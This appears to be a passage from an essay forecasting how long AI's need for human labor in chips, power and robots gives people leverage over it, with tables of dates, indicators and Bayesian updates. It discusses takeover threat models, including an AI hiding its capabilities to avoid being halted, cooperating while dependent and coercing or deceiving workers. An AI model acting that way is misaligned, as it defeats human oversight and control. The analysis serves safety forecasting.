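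The third row produces something like Cotra's forecast by assuming a 70 percent chance of capable robots by 2033 and a 75 percent chance that the delay is only five years. The fourth row assumes an 80 percent chance that robots arrive after 2045 or never, and that a 25-year delay is the most likely. A reader who finds Cotra's conclusion plausible should check whether the third row's two probabilities seem plausible too.

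The central estimate has a median of about 2051, but it is rough, particularly at the early end. Changing the chance of a five-year delay after early robots from 40 percent to 20 or 60 percent moves the figure for 2040 to 7 or 21 percent, respectively. Using single dates also bunches the results. If the early robots' arrival were spread over several years, the probability before early 2036 would be perhaps 5 percent, a tenth of Cotra's figure.

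None of these rows includes small self-replicating machines. If they have an independent 5 percent chance of working by 2040, the central figure for that year rises from 14 to 18 percent, and with a 15 percent chance it rises to 27 percent. The dates for the chip stage, when AI could survive but not yet grow, are two to four years earlier in the first two delay cases, because the doublings happen after that stage.

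One easy mistake with this method is to split the forecast into too many steps. Multiplying ten steps with an 80 percent chance each gives only an 11 percent chance that all of them succeed. That is right only if each 80 percent already assumes that all the previous steps have succeeded, and people tend to forget how much more likely a later step becomes once AI has managed the earlier ones.

The other mistake is to subtract one median from another to find the time between two milestones. The Redwood post gives medians about 3.5 years apart for parity in AI research and for AI that beats the top experts at everything. Yet if the first milestone arrives before 2035, the post's median wait for the second is only about 1.75 years. The medians are further apart than this partly because each step has a small chance of taking extremely long, and those chances add up over successive steps and push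 the later median back. An early first milestone also suggests that progress is fast. So if AI reaches one of these milestones earlier than forecast, the expected wait for the next is shorter than the gap between the published medians.

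## How long human leverage would last under short and long robotics timelines

A late date for self-sufficient AI doesn't guarantee people many years of leverage. The period of leverage starts only when AI could threaten human control, so its length is

date AI stops needing human labor − date AI could threaten human control.

The period of human leverage could be short even if both dates are late. People might also be unable to use that leverage, because they would have to notice a threat, agree to act, and stop work without ruining themselves.

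### From three years to 24

Nobody could observe the starting date directly. Cotra considered forecasting when AI systems could take over the world by working together, but found it too unclear what would count as a takeover. A rough substitute is the date when people no longer contribute anything useful to AI research, which her forecasts put at about early 2031. That date could come sooner, since Kokotajlo's forecast for the AI Futures Project is that AI will do all of a company's coding by mid-2028. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the cognitive abilities for self-sufficiency by 2036. The table below uses 2031 and 2036 as starting dates.

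Human leverage would last longer if AI had to make new chips. Machines could make them without people around 2040 on the short robotics timeline and around 2055 on the long one. An AI that rationed its existing chips would need people only until machines could run its power supply and make robots and spare parts. If that happened two years after enough robots existed, the dates would be 2036 and 2053. The AI would also have to take over robots that had been doing other work.

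| How AI stops needing people | Leverage from 2031 | Leverage from 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Short timeline, with a software update that makes existing robots capable (2034) | 3 years | None |
| Short timeline, using existing chips (2036) | 5 years | None |
| Short timeline, making new chips (2040) | 9 years | 4 years |
| Long timeline, using existing chips (2053) | 22 years | 17 years |
| Long timeline, making new chips (2055) | 24 years | 19 years |

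"None" means that AI could do without people by the time it could threaten them, so its need for labor would never protect anyone.

The earlier forecast assigned probabilities to several robot dates and delays. If AI could threaten control from 2031 and had to make its own chips, those probabilities imply a 14 percent chance that human leverage would last only about three years and a 34 percent chance that it would last 11 years or less, with a median of about 16 years. These figures treat the starting date as fixed, which probably makes them too optimistic.

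### More capable AI would bring robots sooner

In the table's longest cases, AI can threaten human control in 2031, but nobody can build a good industrial robot until the end of 2045. That is possible, but it would be strange if such a capable AI failed to solve the problem for nearly 15 years, or if companies didn't ask it to try.

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because some remote jobs already require real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction. Cotra's post on Planned Obsolescence likewise treats automated AI research as the main cause of automated AI production, because most of the remaining work would be building and deploying enough machines.

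Forethought gives two reasons to expect some delay anyway. Robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to double in efficiency, while AI algorithms take a year or less. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as training ends, but would need years to make millions of robots.

A simple calculation shows how much the delay might shrink. Suppose the 24 years from 2031 to 2055 assume no special help from AI, and that capable AI could do a fraction *f* of the remaining work *k* times as fast. The period of leverage would then be

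24 × (1 − *f* + *f* ÷ *k*) years.

If AI did half of the work ten times as fast, 24 years would become 13, and if it did 80 percent of the work that fast, about seven. The rest of the work would include building factories and running robots until they broke. Someone still has to test whether a better elbow joint lasts four years, even though an AI can design it in an afternoon.

Slow AI progress in general would make a long robotics timeline more plausible, but it would also delay the date when AI could first threaten human control. If AI could first do so in 2045 and make its own chips in 2055, people would have ten years of leverage, only one year more than in the short timeline's slowest case. A forecaster who expects decades of leverage has to believe specifically that robots will lag far behind dangerous AI.

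### Needing workers and having to obey them

Even while humans had leverage, an AI that needed their labor might not need any particular person's. Mohseni proves in a bargaining model that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, however much the AI depends on the work.

Suppose repairing a power line is worth $1 million a day to an AI, and 50 crews would each do it for $5,000. The AI would pay about $5,000. The crews could demand far more only if all 50 refused to work for less, or if only one of them could do the repair. Specialists who polish lithography mirrors therefore have more leverage than truck drivers, even though AI needs both, because few other people can do their work.

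Several labour disputes in South Korea tested workers' leverage in 2026. After protests, Samsung agreed to pay some employees bonuses of more than US$400,000, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026). Workers much further up the supply chain had leverage too. Chen (2026) reported in *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* that a strike by concrete-truck drivers disrupted the construction of chip plants for Samsung and SK hynix.

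Workers found it harder to stay united. The Samsung deal paid chip employees up to 100 times as much as smartphone staff, and about 18,000 members left the company's largest union, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026). The union lost its majority, leaving three unions of similar size. By November, workers were forming a sixth union, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung Electronics faces push for sixth labor union amid alleged internal rifts* (2026).

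These workers wanted a share of the profits from AI, not control over it. Hyundai's union came closer to using its leverage against automation when it declared that "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement." The Straits Times reports that a stoppage at Hyundai could cost more than 18.7 billion won (about US$13 million) an hour, so the threat was serious. If such agreements spread to power companies and chip factories, they could postpone the date when AI no longer depends on people. But strikes give companies another reason to automate.

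Workers might not know when to act, either. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, every highly capable AI that wants to keep running has a reason to seem less capable, whether or not it is hostile. People could therefore be several years into the period of leverage before they realized it had begun.

### Who would suffer from a strike

Workers may find it hard to stop AI without hurting themselves and everyone else. The table gives rough estimates for a large data center connected to the grid.

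| Who stops work | When AI would lose computing capacity | Harm to other people |
|---|---|---|
| Builders and chip workers | Growth would slow within months, but existing chips would last for years | Shortages of cars, phones and other goods |
| Data center technicians | Weeks to years, depending on when cooling or power equipment failed | Loss of services that use the data center |
| All grid operators and line crews | Days to weeks | Widespread blackouts |
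| Operators who cut power only to data centers | Minutes, or days with backup generators | Loss of services that use the data centers |

Cutting power only to data centers looks like people's best option, because it is quick and leaves homes and hospitals connected. But it would stop working once data centers had their own solar panels and batteries. A strike by chip workers would still give people leverage, but the workers would have to go without pay for years while the AI used the chips it already had.

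The harm in the last column would grow as people came to rely on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists human dependence among the reasons an "off switch" may not be enough. A government might be able to shut down the AI that runs its hospitals, payments and food deliveries but be unwilling to accept the consequences.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models why people might let this happen. In the model, some people keep the ability to live without AI, and others rely on it. The independent people have slightly fewer children in normal times, but only they have children during a major AI failure. If the chance of failure is *p* per human generation and independence reduces a person's number of children by a fraction *c*, long-run population growth is fastest when a share *p* ÷ *c* of people are independent.

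Suppose each generation of AI has a 0.1 percent chance of failing, and 25 AI generations pass in each human generation. Then *p* is 1 − 0.999²⁵, or about 2.5 percent. If *c* is 20 percent, the share that maximizes growth is only about 12 percent. That might be too few people to keep control of AI. Counting children is a crude way to represent the benefits of technology, but the reasoning also applies to companies. A company that keeps staff who can work without AI pays for them every year and may never need them.

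### AI-directed human labor

Workers could lose their leverage long before robots replaced them, because AI-directed human labor requires better AI but not better robots. Forethought imagines workers wearing phones with cameras and microphones while AI watches them work, advises them in real time and coordinates large projects. It thinks companies could adopt this quite quickly, depending on regulation and how well people adapted.

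Specialists who can now hold out for better terms would become as interchangeable as the 50 repair crews. If AI had already taken most office jobs, many people would have few other ways to earn a living and would accept worse terms.

If Lee is right that AI could direct a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do all the work, it could do so by about 2035 on the long robotics timeline. An AI that could threaten control from 2031 would then depend on particular specialists for only about four years, though it would need human physical labor until the 2050s. Even after 2035, specialists would keep some leverage in the first weeks of a strike, before AI had trained replacements for dangerous jobs such as splicing high-voltage cables.

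A small market already exists for work that AI agents assign to people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) describes RentAHuman, a website that launched in February 2026 and reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), the tasks include taking a photograph, tasting food and attending a meeting, and it is unclear how the site operates or who funds it. Although signing up for a website is very different from repairing a power station, the site's figures suggest that many people don't mind taking instructions from AI if it pays them.

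People might also work for a hostile AI because they didn't know it was hostile or because they were afraid. Cotra thinks an AI could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what it needs. The smallest crew estimated earlier was several hundred thousand people, and keeping that many at work would require something like a functioning economy, whereas a few hundred might require only one loyal company.

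A government that believed AI was essential to its security could make up for a shortage of willing workers by banning strikes, ordering people back to work or sending soldiers to replace them. Binder notes that if an automated economy doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start has four times the output of its rival. A government facing that prospect might see a strike against AI as a threat to the country, even if the strikers were right about the danger.

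But no single government controls all the workers. AI's chip supply depends on people in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and elsewhere, so workers or governments in any of these countries could interrupt it. Mohseni notes that this leverage belongs to whoever controls the scarce input. In one of his examples, a small group that controls the input does well until AI is almost independent, while everyone else needs the AI to care about them long before then.

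### What the need for millions of workers still prevents

Human leverage protects most reliably against extinction, and this protection doesn't depend on anyone being willing to strike. It holds even if AI directs human workers, because the AI still needs living people to carry out its instructions.

A large workforce also makes a conspiracy hard to hide. Suppose everyone who knowingly helps an AI take over has an independent one in 10,000 chance of exposing it. With *n* helpers, the chance that nobody does is

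(1 − 0.0001)^*n*.

The chance that no helper exposes the plan is then 90 percent with 1,000 helpers, 37 percent with 10,000 and less than one in 20,000 with 100,000. But most workers wouldn't have to know about the plan, and a miner who digs quartz for a living would have nothing to expose. The need for many workers therefore protects people much better against a plan that requires many knowing accomplices than against an AI that runs ordinary companies.

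People might also resist earlier and more strongly than many AI scenarios assume. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes scenarios in which people gradually lose control and hardly anyone fights back. He argues that they include many processes that make things worse but almost none that slow them down. He expects the mere prospect of very advanced AI to provoke political movements and perhaps serious conflict. The disputes in South Korea support him, since unions there are demanding protection from humanoids that their employers have barely begun to use. The disputes are weaker evidence that workers would act against a threat to everyone, because workers who strike for a bonus or a job guarantee receive it themselves.

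Resistance would work best early, before AI had alternatives to human help. Mohseni argues that an AI whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms later. People who expect to lose from that growth may therefore do better to halt it while they can, even if a binding promise would have been better for both sides. Leverage only gives them time to make AI care about human interests or to build a way to enforce its promises.

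If people could still damage AI after it stopped needing their labor, they could keep a different kind of leverage. In Mohseni's model, if people need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as before AI, they have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of what a fully independent AI could produce. This becomes harder as AI grows. If people could destroy only a fixed number of power plants, and those plants accounted for 20 percent of output today, they would account for only 10 percent after output doubled.

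### Losing political power before AI is independent

People could also lose power to whoever controls AI, even if AI never turns against anyone. Binder argues that governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers who live off oil can often ignore their people, and full automation "could make every state a petrostate."

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They point out that even dictators need people to staff the police and army, and that those people can refuse orders. Governments also need educated workers, which has encouraged them to provide schools and extend political rights. If AI replaced both workers and security forces, elections might continue, but governments would have less reason to respect the results. Strikes would also lose their force because employers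 could use AI instead.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments could solve the problem just by sharing out the profits from AI, because people would then rely for their income on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

People could begin to lose leverage well before AI could sustain itself. On the long robotics timeline, AI might do most office work by the mid-2030s while people still repaired the power lines. Accountants would lose most of their bargaining power, and electricians might gain some. Governments could also replace soldiers with drones long before machines could replace every chip worker.

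Tax systems may delay the loss of human leverage. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the European Union, where governments tax labor more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation raises production by 12 percent but moves income from workers to more lightly taxed owners of capital. Automating more public services worsens the resulting budget problem in all but two member countries. A government in this position still needs its workers' taxes, unlike a petrostate. Replacing those taxes with taxes on AI profits is the obvious way to pay for pensions and hospitals, but it would make the government more like a petrostate.

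Norway shows that a country can be both rich in oil and democratic. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites it as a counterexample because it puts its oil profits into a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive a new source of wealth if they are already in place. But Norway still needs its citizens to teach, build, pay taxes and serve in the army, and no country has yet tested whether a democracy can last when its government doesn't need them for any of this.

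### What the physical-barrier argument predicts

The two parts of the physical-barrier argument, about removing people and about defying them, turn out to have very different time limits.

| | Short robotics timeline | Long robotics timeline |
|---|---|---|
| An AI with long-term goals avoids killing everyone | Until about 2036 to 2040 | Until about 2053 to 2055 |
| It avoids defying the specialists it needs | Until AI can direct replacements, perhaps the early 2030s | The same, perhaps 2035 |
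| It avoids defying people in general | Until it has enough robots, or a government or company that can keep people working | The same, but robots take much longer |

The prediction about extinction is fairly strong, because an AI that wanted to keep running and understood its own supply chain would have to wait until it could maintain that chain without people. The prediction about defiance is much weaker, because AI could replace, deceive or pay the workers it needed. Cotra notes that it might even rule the world while people still did important physical work. Rulers have often depended completely on people who had no say in how they lived. Slaveholders, for example, kept people enslaved because they needed their labor.

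On a long robotics timeline, the argument rules out early extinction but allows decades in which AI gives the orders and people maintain the equipment. On a short timeline, that arrangement might last only a few years before AI no longer needed people.

The argument also implies that a hostile AI would have good reason to cooperate with people, and to help them build robots, while it depended on them. A friendly AI would do the same, so years of good behavior while people had leverage would be weak evidence about how AI would treat them afterward.

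## Signs that human leverage over AI infrastructure is ending

Repair logs, staffing figures and robot failure rates could show how close an AI is to sustaining its own compute and power without people, but its good behavior can't. Forecasters have to rely on these figures because nobody is likely to run a direct test.

The table lists six signs in the order they should appear. The thresholds are judgments, and the dates are estimates based on the short and long robotics timelines.

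| Sign | Who publishes it | Late 2026 | Threshold | Short timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians per megawatt, and days a large AI data center runs with nobody inside | No one regularly | About 5 per megawatt; no long run reported with liquid-cooled GPUs | 0.5 per megawatt, and 365 days with deliberate faults | About 2030 | Early 2030s |
| Robot working hours between failures, and cost per hour of human-equivalent work | Robot makers, selectively | Nine days of walking on a treadmill; no industrial figure | 1,000 hours, and $15 | 2032 | 2046 |
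| Power plant and line repairs finished with nobody on site | No one | Close to zero, apart from remote resets | 90% in one region for a year, including a major storm | Mid-2030s | Late 2040s |
| Share of the labor in a robot, including all its parts, that machines do | No one, though capital's share of spending is a rough substitute | Unknown, but low | 90%, with no essential part below 50% | 2036 | 2053 |
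| Share of repairs to chip-making tools that machines do | No one | Close to zero | 90% at one advanced fab for a year | Late 2030s | Mid-2050s |
| People AI production needs | No one | 720,000 to 35 million, depending on who counts | 100,000, then 1,000 | About 2040 | About 2055 |

### What crossing each threshold would mean

The figure of five technicians per megawatt comes from dividing the 150,000 essential data center workers in the earlier count by the 30,000 megawatts that AI chips use. Large new sites probably need fewer. At half a technician per megawatt, a 100-megawatt site would have 50 people, or about 12 at any hour. If such a site ran for a year with nobody inside, technicians could no longer stop AI by walking out. Line crews and chip workers still could, and the operator might have gotten through the year by installing spare pumps instead of robots. This sign should therefore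 change a forecast of self-sufficiency very little.

Robot durability matters much more. The cost of an hour of human-equivalent work is

(*P* ÷ *L* + *m*) ÷ *s*,

where *P* is the robot's price, *L* is the number of hours it works before it wears out, *m* is the hourly cost of power, repairs and supervision, and *s* is its speed relative to a person. Industrial humanoids cost $30,000 to $150,000, according to Blake (2026), in *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026*. One recent order falls within that range. Humanoid.guide's *Hyperscale Data plans OPR-R2 humanoid robot deployment* reports that a data center company in Michigan is buying 143 humanoids from AGIBOT for $13.4 million, or about $94,000 each. The next table compares that price with the $20,000 Tesla is aiming for, assuming that the robots work at half human speed and that *m* is $3.

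| Price | Lasts 2,000 hours | Lasts 23,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $94,000 | $100 an hour | $14 an hour |
| $20,000 | $26 an hour | $8 an hour |

The durable $94,000 robot is cheaper to use than the flimsy $20,000 one, so falling prices alone would be weak evidence. No humanoid seems close to the threshold yet. Blake says humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while industrial shifts last eight to 12. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (August 2026) reported that people still worked faster than the robots. If robots crossed the threshold, companies would buy them for ordinary work, and the surge in demand that Denain and Rivière imagine could begin.

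Once machines could repair a region's grid through a major storm, AI would no longer be vulnerable to a strike by line crews, one of the fastest ways to shut it down. Data centers with their own solar panels and batteries could give AI some protection sooner, so another sign to track is how many megawatts of AI computing run entirely on such supplies.

If machines did 90 percent of the labor needed to make a robot, a fairly small human workforce could probably maintain a fleet of 1.4 million. Nobody measures this share, but Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* describes a similar measure, the network-adjusted private capital share, which is the fraction of spending on a product that goes to capital rather than labor across the whole supply chain. If the maker of a $100 motor pays $30 to workers, $20 to the owners of its equipment and $50 to suppliers, and $20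 of the suppliers' money also goes to owners, the share is 40 percent. At 100 percent, production could reproduce itself without labor.

Capital's share in electronics is flat or falling slightly, which gives no sign of anything unusual so far. Only two of the lab's 12 indicators show strong evidence of an economic takeoff. Capital's share can also rise because a company raises its prices, even if no workers leave. Official figures can also be slow to appear. In August 2025, the newest number in FRED's *Capital Share for Manufacturing* series for American makers of chips and electronic components was for 2022. Capital accounted for 17.4 percent of their costs that year, down from 19.3 percent in 2021.

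Data on the share of chip-tool repairs done by robots could be available early, since Samsung plans to start using maintenance robots in 2028. Chipmakers should weight repairs by the hours a technician would need, because changing a filter and rebuilding a vacuum chamber would otherwise count equally. If robots did more than 90 percent of this work, fab technicians would lose most of their leverage, but the people who make mirrors and photoresists would keep theirs.

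The number of people AI production needs is probably still rising. CSIS calls skilled labor a binding constraint on building data centers, and reports that the main American electricians' union wants to bring more than 100,000 new electricians into the trade. If AI production needed fewer than 100,000 people in total, an AI could replace strikers from a much larger pool of people willing to follow its instructions. If it needed fewer than 1,000, the group might be small enough to coerce or to keep a secret.

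### Humanoids or any machine that does the job

In their debate, Cotra and Lee each named signs to watch over the next two to three years. Cotra would plot the quality of robot hands and the rate at which manufacturers make humanoids. If hands stay poor, she would ask whether somebody could build a great one for $100 million, since a lack of funding is a smaller obstacle than a lack of know-how. She also expects general-purpose robot control to improve, and would lengthen her forecast for the robot route if it stagnated. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, what they can do, and particularly what they cost to buy and repair. A rapid rise in their numbers would suggest to him that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good.

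Lee and Cotra disagree about whether specialized machines count as a sign. Lee calls humanoids "a canary in the coal mine" because he expects companies to keep pairing fixed robots with people. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential. If humanoids kept taking a larger share of jobs, he could imagine that share reaching 100 percent after a decade or so. Cotra sees his point, but she counts any machine that takes over tasks in AI production.

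Output of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months, but most of them are for research or publicity. Installations of industrial robots, by contrast, were flat worldwide in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and fell in the United States, Germany and Italy. They grew 33 percent in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its chips, but some of those robots may have gone to other industries.

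Specialized robots should count as much as any others if they remove the need for a person, as a cable-swapping arm might. But Lee is right that sales of machines that still need somebody nearby are weak evidence of how much AI infrastructure depends on people. Counting the sites that run with nobody present would help settle the dispute more than counting either kind of robot.

### The robotics questions of 2026

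In April 2026, when Denain and Rivière published their production estimates, Epoch AI and the forecasting site Metaculus opened a series of questions about robotics. These were some of the forecasts on Metaculus in early December.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When could general-purpose robots put up a small house without human help? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
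| What share of high-precision reducers will Chinese companies ship by the end of 2030? | 67.3% | 11 |
| Will any military use at least 5,000 four-legged robots in an active conflict zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 |
| Will Russian or Ukrainian forces deploy a million unmanned ground vehicles in one year before 2031? | 25% | 53 |
| How many criteria for widespread household robots will the United States meet before 2033? | 3.77 | 18 |

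The house question is the most relevant to AI production. Its date is about eight months after the first capable robot appears on the short timeline, and two years after the August 2030 estimate that Metaculus forecasters gave in June for robots that can build a personal computer. But house builders can choose a flat site and dry weather, so robots that can build a house may still be unable to repair storm damage.

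The $500 billion project would affect when there are enough robots more than when the first good one appears. Military orders could have a similar effect, since wars have often sped up production. If China made a larger share of reducers, the need for human labor would stay the same, but Chinese workers and officials would hold more of the leverage.

Few people have answered these questions, and their forecasts change a lot. The forecast for the $500 billion project changed by nine percentage points in a week. On the question about four-legged robots, Metaculus forecasters gave a 40 percent chance in June, down from 50 percent in December. None of the questions in the table covers how long robots work between failures or how many people help them.

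### How the signs mislead

A robot that seems autonomous may have a person controlling it remotely. At a Tesla event in 2024, people helped control the humanoid robots that served drinks and chatted with guests. The Metaculus question *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots by the end of 2027?* excludes robots that people control directly, which is a sensible rule for any similar question.

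Suppose a million robots each work 16 hours a day, and one operator oversees every ten. That takes 280,000 operators working 40-hour weeks. The robots would replace about 1.5 million manual workers, so AI would need far fewer people, but the operators could still stop the whole fleet. Companies should therefore report minutes of human help per robot hour, including help from abroad.

Staff counts can also understate how many people do the work. If a data center cuts its own technicians from 100 to 20 and brings in 70 contractors, its reported staff falls by 80 percent, but the number of people doing the work falls by only 10 percent. Entry records that cover everyone on site would include the contractors.

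Demonstrations usually show the best attempt. A robot that succeeds 56 percent of the time, as Figure's did in unfamiliar homes, has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries, and the company can publish only a successful one. The checklist for claims about automated factories also applies here.

Sales figures include many robots that do little useful work. The Michigan company's order comes to nearly five robots per megawatt at its present size, about the same as the estimated number of essential technicians. But the first 30 will go to a laboratory that collects training data, in an area with bays for remote operators. The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). GXO will pay for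 them as a service, so a renewed contract would be better evidence of useful work than the announcement. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* also emphasizes renewals, as well as how much customers use the robots, how often people intervene, and how much maintenance the robots need.

The signs can also be too reassuring. Companies may keep employing people for work that machines could do, and if better software enabled existing robots to take over more of the work, the number of people AI needed could collapse within months. Anyone relying on these signs should therefore also count the durable robots that already exist, whatever they can do today. None of the six signs would warn of the small self-replicating machines that Cotra considers possible.

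### Updating a forecast

If the number of people AI needs fell to 1,000, that would change a forecast more than any other sign, but it would come too late to give much warning. Among the earlier signs, durable robots that do industrial work cheaply should change a forecast most, because they would largely settle whether robot hardware is good enough.

Take as a prior the earlier estimate of when capable robots will arrive: a 35 percent chance by 2033, 40 percent between then and 2045, and 25 percent later or never. Suppose that by the end of 2028 an independent test finds robots working 1,000 hours between failures, for less than $15 per human-equivalent hour, in a real factory. If capable robots are going to arrive by 2033, the chance of seeing this result by 2028 might be 50 percent. It might be 10 percent if they will arrive between 2033 and 2045, and 2 percent if they will come later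 or never. The updated chance that they arrive by 2033 is then

(0.35 × 0.50) ÷ (0.35 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.02) = 0.175 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 80 percent.

The next table extends this to the growth stage, using the same delays as the earlier forecast. It also shows the results if no robot passes the test by then, or if the only news is that manufacturers made 500,000 humanoids in 2028. The chances of seeing that production figure are 60, 40 and 30 percent. Each row starts from the prior.

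| Evidence by the end of 2028 | Capable robots by 2033 | Growth stage by 2040 | Growth stage by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 35% | 14% | 34% |
| Durable, cheap robots in a factory | 80% | 32% | 63% |
| No such robots | 22% | 9% | 26% |
| 500,000 humanoids made in a year | 47% | 19% | 43% |

Finding durable robots by 2028 would more than double the estimated chance of reaching the growth stage by 2040. Not finding them would change the estimate less, because they might not exist by then even on the short timeline. High robot output would raise the estimate modestly, since companies could sell half a million robots that still needed constant help.

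Evidence from chip factories would mostly change the expected delay after capable robots arrive. The earlier forecast gives a 40 percent chance of a five-year delay if robots come early. Suppose machines were doing 90 percent of the maintenance at an advanced fab by the end of 2033. If this was four times as likely with a five-year delay as with a 12-year delay, and 20 times as likely as with a longer one, the chance of a five-year delay would rise to 80 percent. After both signs, the chance of reaching the growth stage by 2040 would be about 0.80 × 0.80, or 64 percent.

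All of these likelihoods are guesses, and readers who disagree can substitute their own. Writing them down before the evidence arrives reduces the temptation to choose numbers that protect an existing view.

### What nobody measures, and who could

The most important missing measurement is the map of AI production that Cotra proposes. She suggests starting with how physically automated TSMC and power production are, then working through the whole stack. Statistical agencies already have job counts and input-output tables, and a research group such as Epoch AI could combine them with interviews at mines, fabs and utilities. The hard part would be finding out which workers AI could do without.

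Other measurements would mostly require organizations to share what they already know. Utilities could record whether anyone visited the site of each repair. Companies that rent out robots need to know how often the robots break down. Chip-equipment makers keep service records, and SEMI could set a common definition of a machine repair. Data center operators could publish the longest period each site ran without a visitor.

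Advanced chipmakers may not want to disclose how much of their work is automated. Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks* describes Cotra's views on a similar problem, getting AI companies to reveal how much of their research AI does. Companies could report to an independent body that publishes only an industry total, but Cotra doubts this would keep them anonymous, because there are so few that people could guess whose numbers were whose. Advanced chipmaking has the same problem, with even fewer large firms.

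A government agency could instead collect the figures confidentially. Cotra sees the appeal but thinks a small agency without enough technical staff would struggle to interpret them quickly or issue a credible warning. She prefers public disclosure because outsiders could then argue about which measures matter. She also wants AI companies to publish their best internal test results on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, instead of whenever they release a product. Robot makers could report their robots' working hours and failures on a fixed schedule too, so that a missing report would be a reason to ask questions.
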